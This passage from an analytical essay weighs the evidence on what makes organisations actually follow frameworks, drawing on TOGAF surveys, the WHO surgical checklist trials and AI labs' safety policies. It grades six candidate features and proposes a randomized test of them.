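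Foorthuis and colleagues reply that impressions are a respectable measure of performance and that "objective" figures such as costs also depend on many things besides the architecture. That argument is fair for benefits but weaker for conformance, which an independent reviewer could have checked by examining a sample of projects.

The direction of causation is uncertain too. Assessments may make teams comply, or teams that already comply may be happy to let architects assess them. A determined chief information officer might also cause both.

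Finally, the survey measured conformance to each organisation's own architecture, so an organisation could get a perfect score even if nobody there had read the TOGAF manual. The Australian university's architects similarly followed their own process and ignored TOGAF's. The results are evidence about why project teams follow their employer's rules, which is only part of what makes a published framework useful.

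### The surgical safety checklist

Medicine has better evidence about causation. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include who the patient is, whether the patient has had antibiotics in time, and whether all the sponges are accounted for.

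*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports the results of introducing a checklist at eight hospitals, in places ranging from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the change and 3,955 after it. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the complication rate fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent.

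The hospitals had a lot of support. At each one, a local investigator led the project and the administration had to back it. The researchers told each local team where its existing practice was weak, and staff adjusted the checklist to fit their routine. The lead researchers also visited every site.

The cause of the improvement is less clear. Staff carried out all six tracked safety steps in 34 per cent of operations before the checklist and 57 per cent after it, which could explain some of the gain. But at one hospital that figure was 94 per cent in both periods, and complications still fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. Something untracked, such as the new team briefings, may have helped there, or the improvement may have had nothing to do with the checklist. The study had no control group, and staff knew that researchers were studying them.

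Starting in July 2010, the government of Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Hospitals reported using it in 92 per cent of operations from April to June 2010, and in at least 98 per cent after that. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals during three months before each hospital adopted a checklist and three months after, more than 200,000 operations in all. The death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, and both changes could easily be due to chance.

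The checklist may still have had a small benefit. The results are consistent with anything from a 20 per cent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 per cent increase. That rules out the 43 per cent reduction in deaths that an earlier analysis of three studies had suggested. But if the checklist did cause the fall in the death rate from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, it prevented about 64 deaths in three months.

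### Why was there no clear benefit in Ontario?

Staff may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reports that Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote the editorial published with the study, doubted that hospitals had used the checklist as often as they said. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist for only 39 per cent of operations after it became mandatory. Deaths there fell only among patients whose checklist was complete. Careful use may not explain that difference, because staff may have been least likely to finish the checklist when a patient was already in serious trouble.

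Leape also thought that three months was too short for an effect to appear. That is hard to reconcile with the original study, in which Haynes and colleagues resumed collecting data in the first week of use and finished in about three months at most of the sites. His explanation works only if the extra support made those hospitals learn much faster.

Support during rollout is a popular explanation for whether a framework is used. *International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist* describes Ontario's introduction of the checklist as rapid, with little organised implementation. The province did not require team training. Yet 97 of the 101 hospitals told Urbach and colleagues they had used an educational programme or another special measure, though the quality of these efforts is unknown.

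Or the checklist may work less well than the early studies suggested. Hospitals that see an improvement are more likely to publish it, and people tend to perform better when observed. Ontario's patients were also at lower risk, since about 61 per cent had operations that did not require a hospital stay, compared with about 10 per cent in the original eight hospitals. That difference does not fully explain the result, because the death rate among Ontario patients who did stay in hospital also fell only slightly, from 1.71 to 1.58 per cent. Some of those who introduced the checklist across Canada objected to the study's method in a commentary published by Longwoods.

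Supporters of careful implementation often cite South Carolina, where hospitals could volunteer for a twelve-step programme to introduce the checklist. Deaths after surgery fell by 22 per cent at hospitals that completed the programme (Harvard Gazette, *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths*) and did not change over the same period at hospitals that did not take part (PSNet, *Mortality trends after voluntary checklist based surgical safety collaborative*). But only 14 hospitals finished the programme and 44 chose not to join (Healthcare IT News, *WHO checklist leads to fewer post-surgery deaths*), and those willing to complete twelve voluntary steps may well have been improving anyway.

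The strongest evidence comes from a trial at two Norwegian hospitals, reported in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes (2015)*. Five surgical specialties received the checklist one after another, in random order, over ten months. The order therefore didn't depend on how keen the surgeons were, and the specialties still waiting served as a comparison group. Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues (2019) report in *Causal analysis of World Health Organizationʼs surgical safety checklist implementation quality* that complications and the length of hospital stays both fell.

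So a document can change results when people use it. But we can't tell from the trial which part of the rollout mattered, because it randomized only when each specialty started, not which surgeons had a local leader. Haugen and colleagues suspected that the quality of implementation was key. That is plausible, but teams that use a checklist well may also be better in other ways.

AI developers should also be cautious about applying the surgical result to their own work. A surgical team can use the checklist several times a day, and a hospital can count deaths and infections within a month. An AI lab releases a few major models a year and hopes never to observe the disaster that its framework is meant to prevent. The checklist also takes a surgeon a few minutes, while a safety framework may take a lab weeks.

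### Six candidate features, graded

These studies and the cases from AI and enterprise architecture suggest six features that might make people use a framework. The grades below rate the evidence that each feature increases *use*, whether or not that use does any good. Evidence is experimental if researchers randomly assigned the feature or something close to it, correlational if they compared many organisations or people without random assignment, and anecdotal if it comes from a few cases or participants' accounts.

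| Feature | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A gate on a decision that someone has to make anyway | Design approvals at the Australian university; Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | Anecdotal |
| A named owner who can stop the work | Responsible AI staff without this power often fail to get problems fixed | Anecdotal |
| Checking by someone outside the team | The Dutch survey | Correlational for checking, anecdotal for the checker's independence |
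| Help in the team's own tools and routines | The Dutch survey; requests from people using fairness checklists | Correlational for help, anecdotal for building it into tools |
| Specific tests | Programmers told to store passwords securely | Experimental |
| Bearable cost | Rules that Anthropic kept and rules that it dropped | Anecdotal |

Of these features, specific tests have the best evidence, although the programmers in those experiments had one short task and were instructed by the people paying them. The Dutch survey suggests that people who write rules underestimate how vague those rules are. Of the respondents who only had to apply an architecture, 40 per cent said its rules were frequently or always open to several interpretations, compared with 21 per cent of those who only created one. A lab could find its vague clauses with little effort by asking five engineers, separately, what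 each clause requires them to do.

The next predictor is whether anyone checks that the framework is being followed, but Foorthuis and colleagues didn't ask who did the assessments. The case for an outside checker rests on examples such as Ontario, where hospitals reported nearly perfect use of the checklist and had strong reasons to report high use.

A gate probably works best on a decision that has to be made anyway, such as whether to fund a project or release a model. A team can skip a meeting that exists only for the framework, but somebody has to decide to launch a product. OpenAI's new reviews fit this description because they happen before its staff can use a model, but we still need evidence that such a review has stopped a model from being used.

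The survey's closest measure to having a named owner was promotion by managers, which predicted conformance, while formal approval did not. This suggests that a manager who keeps asking about the framework has more influence than one who only signs it. However, a manager can promote a framework without ever stopping a project over it, so this is only indirect evidence that a named owner matters.

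Help is the most intuitive feature on the list, but the statistical support for it is surprisingly thin. A better reason to believe it matters is that surgeons and people using fairness checklists both adapted general lists to their own routines. Deng and colleagues likewise want companies to build responsible AI measures into real workflows instead of treating them as isolated tools. But a team that adapts a list may also remove the items that would have slowed it down.

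People evidently accept some delay and expense to follow a framework. About half of the Dutch respondents said that projects that had to conform started more slowly than others, yet most respondents still reported frequent conformance. The limit probably depends on how much a delay would harm the organisation. Anthropic built expensive safeguards before a launch but withdrew a rule that might have forced it to pause for years.

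### Applying the list to four frameworks

The next table scores four kinds of framework on the six features. For the lab framework, it uses Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as of May 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4.

| Feature | TOGAF | Ethics principles | Fairness checklists | Anthropic's policy, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Left to the adopter | No | Rarely | Yes, before release |
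| Owner who can stop work | Left to the adopter | No | Often unclear | Yes, senior executives |
| Outside checking | Left to the adopter | No | Rarely | In part: outsiders ran tests, insiders decided |
| Help in the team's own tools | Little | No | Where teams adapt the list | Unclear |
| Specific tests | No | No | Mostly questions for discussion | Yes for weapons, less so for automated AI research |
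| Bearable cost | Not if followed in full | Yes | Usually | Yes for the safeguards then required |
| Observed use | Organisations rarely follow its core method | No clear effect on decisions | Some use, with little evidence on decisions | Engineers built the required safeguards |

The framework with the most of the six features had the clearest effect on engineers' work, and those with few had little effect. Ethics principles take almost no effort to follow, so low effort isn't enough to get a framework used. But the list of features comes partly from these same cases, so it was likely to fit them. Four cases are also far too few to show which of the features made the difference to engineers' work.

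Other cases fit this list badly. The US Defense Department's architecture had a gate backed by law, so it should have done well by this list, but officials certified systems without validating what each programme claimed. A gate may therefore achieve little unless someone checks the claims, in which case simply counting features is a mistake. A lab with a gate but no independent tests could be worse off than its score suggests, because approval makes an unexamined model look safe.

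xAI's numerical limit on lying is awkward for the best-supported feature. It was about as specific as a rule can be, and the company still released a model that exceeded it. The programmers who stored passwords securely had no launch to protect, which may be why a clear instruction was enough for them.

Ontario's hospitals are a harder case, because the checklist was specific, easy to use and built into the moments just before and after an operation. If the reported figures are right, nearly everyone used it, as these features would predict, but researchers detected little benefit to patients. If the figures are wrong, the features didn't lead to real use. Either way, designers would be unwise to treat a high score on these features as evidence of safety.

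Some people do the work without any of these features, such as the volunteers whose investigations of bias led their companies to set up full-time responsible AI teams. Individual conviction isn't on the list because an organisation can't write it into a framework, but it may explain some of the success credited to frameworks.

An experiment could separate the effects of these features. A company with 40 product teams that all have to follow the same safety framework could randomly choose 20 to have an outsider check their tests, and separately choose 20 to get an engineer's help running them. Ten teams would have both, ten neither, and ten each one alone. Every team would count in both comparisons, and the company could see whether checking works better when teams also get help. The researchers would need to record which tests each team ran and which releases changed as a result, because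 the teams' own reports could be as flattering as those from Ontario's hospitals.
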